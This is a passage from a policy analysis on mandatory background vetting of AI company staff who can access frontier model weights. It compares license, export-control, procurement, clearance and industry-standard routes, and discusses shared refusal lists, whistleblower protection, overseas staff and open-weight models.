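California's SB 53 protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. An interpretability researcher who found a problem might fall outside that group and have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. A vetting mandate should extend whistleblower protection to everyone it covers. It could also require an outside reviewer to approve any withdrawal of an employee's access within, say, a year of that employee's safety complaint. The company would still need the power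 to suspend access immediately, because a thief could file a complaint to delay losing access.

### Should developers share their refusals?

Nuclear operators must tell one another when they deny someone access. If AI developers did the same, one mistaken denial could end a career. Suppose five companies each wrongly and independently reject 5% of honest applicants. An honest engineer who applied to all five would have about a one in three million chance of being rejected by all of them. If the companies shared their rejections and treated them as final, that chance would be 5%.

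The list would also substantially improve security. If each company's check catches 80% of future thieves, a thief who applies to all five companies has a 67% chance of getting past at least one. If the first company's decision binds the others, the chance falls to 20%. Real companies would rely on much of the same evidence, so their mistakes would overlap and both effects would be smaller.

The Supreme Court has treated exclusion from one workplace as less serious than exclusion from a profession. In *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), it allowed the navy to bar a cook from a weapons factory without a hearing, noting that she could still work elsewhere. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), an aeronautical engineer had lost his clearance, and with it his career, based on statements from informants he never met. The Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorized that procedure.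 A government-backed list of rejected AI engineers would be more like Greene's case, so it would need a hearing outside the company.

A list run by the companies themselves would also raise antitrust questions. In 2010, Apple, Google and four other technology companies settled a Justice Department case over agreements not to recruit one another's staff. A statute could permit a narrower exchange. It might let companies tell one another when they have refused someone access to raw weights, but forbid them to use that refusal as a reason not to hire the person for other work. It might also make each entry expire after a few years unless a reviewer renewed it.

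### Four routes to a mandate

A license condition would come closest to the nuclear system. Congress would forbid companies from training or holding the most capable models without a license, and a regulator would make a vetting program a condition of that license. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US systems for enforcing security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They expect that government-enforced standards would achieve the most security and compliance but impose the greatest burden on companies. They would have a new institute in the Commerce Department enforce the standards, with powers to inspect, fine and suspend operations.

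Congress has shown little sign of creating such a license. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, rules out mandatory licensing for AI development, according to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. A bipartisan bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September would require developers to let the NSA evaluate powerful models before release, but Mills mentions no provisions about staff. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal that circulated in November, would model AI rules on those for nuclear material and place federal examiners inside companies. It contains no vetting rules, but the examiners could inspect a vetting program much as the NRC does.

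The government can already impose a kind of license through export controls, as it did for two Anthropic models in June. The Commerce Department could in principle attach vetting conditions to such licenses. It can also act very quickly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on the day the company had to comply and gave no details of the security concern.

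Export controls would be a weak basis for vetting, though. They can't be used to vet US citizens or green-card holders who stay in the country, and the statute that authorizes them exempts most decisions from ordinary court review. Anthropic accepts in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that sets out a fair and transparent process. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, criticized the order for adding to uncertainty about how the administration will respond to test results. An engineer whose job depended on such an order would have even less chance than her employer to contest it.

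Procurement is easier because the government can set terms for what it buys. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies on matters such as reliability. Those policies don't include staff vetting, but a contract could require it. The think tank IFP (2025) proposed a similar bargain for data centers, in which builders would get federal assistance if they met security requirements, and the government would help screen their staff.

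But a company can decline the contract. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic was on a Pentagon blacklist by June 2026, so a vetting clause in defense contracts would have given Anthropic, a leading developer, no reason to comply. Mitch and colleagues rate this route in the middle for both security and compliance, partly because overly strict requirements would discourage companies from taking part.

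Government clearances would leave the decision to trained investigators with access to intelligence files. They also come with an established appeals process. After *Greene v. McElroy*, President Eisenhower issued an order that still gives most contractor employees a hearing before the government makes a final decision to refuse them a clearance. Courts rarely review these decisions themselves, and in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a federal employment board could not review the merits of a clearance decision.

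Two legal obstacles would remain. First, only US citizens can hold a full clearance, and others can get limited access only in rare cases. Second, the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, which usually rules out a private company's weights. Nuclear weapons designs are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes them secret even when a private person works them out. Congress could write a similar law for weights, but then every foreign researcher who used them directly would need special permission.

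An industry standard would need no new law. Developers could agree on vetting rules and pay independent auditors to check compliance. Opponents of regulation say companies already have strong reasons to protect their models (War on the Rocks, 2025). Mitch and colleagues answer that competition may push companies to protect them less. They expect an industry scheme to have weaker requirements than a government one, though companies might be more willing to follow rules they had helped write.

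The larger problem is that a private standard doesn't count as a federal requirement, so it would not give developers access to FBI records or qualify them for the exceptions in employment law. A developer that followed it would still be in the "voluntary" column of the table above.

| Route | Who decides on an engineer | Who hears the appeal | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| License condition | The developer, under a regulator's rules | An internal reviewer, unless the law adds an outside one | The developer |
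| Procurement condition | The developer, or an agency if the contract says so | The developer or the agency | The government, in part, through the contract price |
| Government clearance | The government | An administrative judge, then an appeal board, for most contractor staff | The government pays for the investigation |
| Audited industry standard | The developer | Whoever the standard names | The developer |

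A narrow law could combine the better parts of these routes. Congress could let developers request FBI checks on people who can copy weights, with the same limits on use as in 10 CFR 73.57, and let rejected engineers appeal to an independent board. This would leave most researchers alone and would not require a license for AI development as a whole. Developers could choose whether to take part, much as presidential memorandum 11 offers help with vetting only to "willing" companies. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues against leaving that choice to developers, because it considers the security of leading developers a national security responsibility, not a private business decision.

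### Staff and servers abroad

A US rule could cover an American company's servers and staff in other countries, but the company might find it hard to comply. It could not get an FBI-style record for a Swiss engineer in Zurich without help from the Swiss authorities, and the GDPR might prevent an office in Dublin from sending the results of a check to headquarters. The simplest solution would be to forbid access to raw weights from countries where adequate vetting isn't possible. Researchers there could still run approved jobs on servers elsewhere.

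The rule would bind foreign developers only if they wanted something from the United States, such as customers or chips. An engineer rejected by every US company could also take a job with a foreign developer. Export law can punish her for taking controlled technology with her, but not for using her general knowledge of how to train models.

Countries have dealt with the same problem for nuclear material by agreeing on principles and leaving the details to each government. The main treaty on protecting nuclear material, strengthened by an amendment that took effect in 2016, requires members to guard their material and facilities against theft and sabotage but does not prescribe a common background check. AI has no comparable treaty, and governments that compete to recruit the same researchers have a reason to keep their rules light.

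### Models that anyone can download

No rule about staff can protect weights that a developer has already published. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that US companies increasingly use open Chinese models because they are cheaper than American ones and, since Kimi arrived, about as good. Officials have considered restricting the Chinese models. A ban could stop American businesses from using them openly, but it would not remove copies held abroad or by people willing to break the law.

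Open models also limit how long vetting can keep a capability from thieves. If open models stay nearly as good as closed ones, someone who fails to steal a newly released model could soon download a comparable one. The delay would be longer for the stronger models that companies have not released, and even a short delay can matter if defenders use it to fix weaknesses that a model could exploit.

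A strict mandate might encourage more open releases. If only companies that kept their weights secret had to pay for vetting and accept inspections, a developer could avoid both by publishing its model. Lawmakers could prevent this by applying the rule from the start of training until release, and by deciding separately which models are too dangerous to publish. Without that second decision, a company could follow the vetting rules and still publish a dangerous model.
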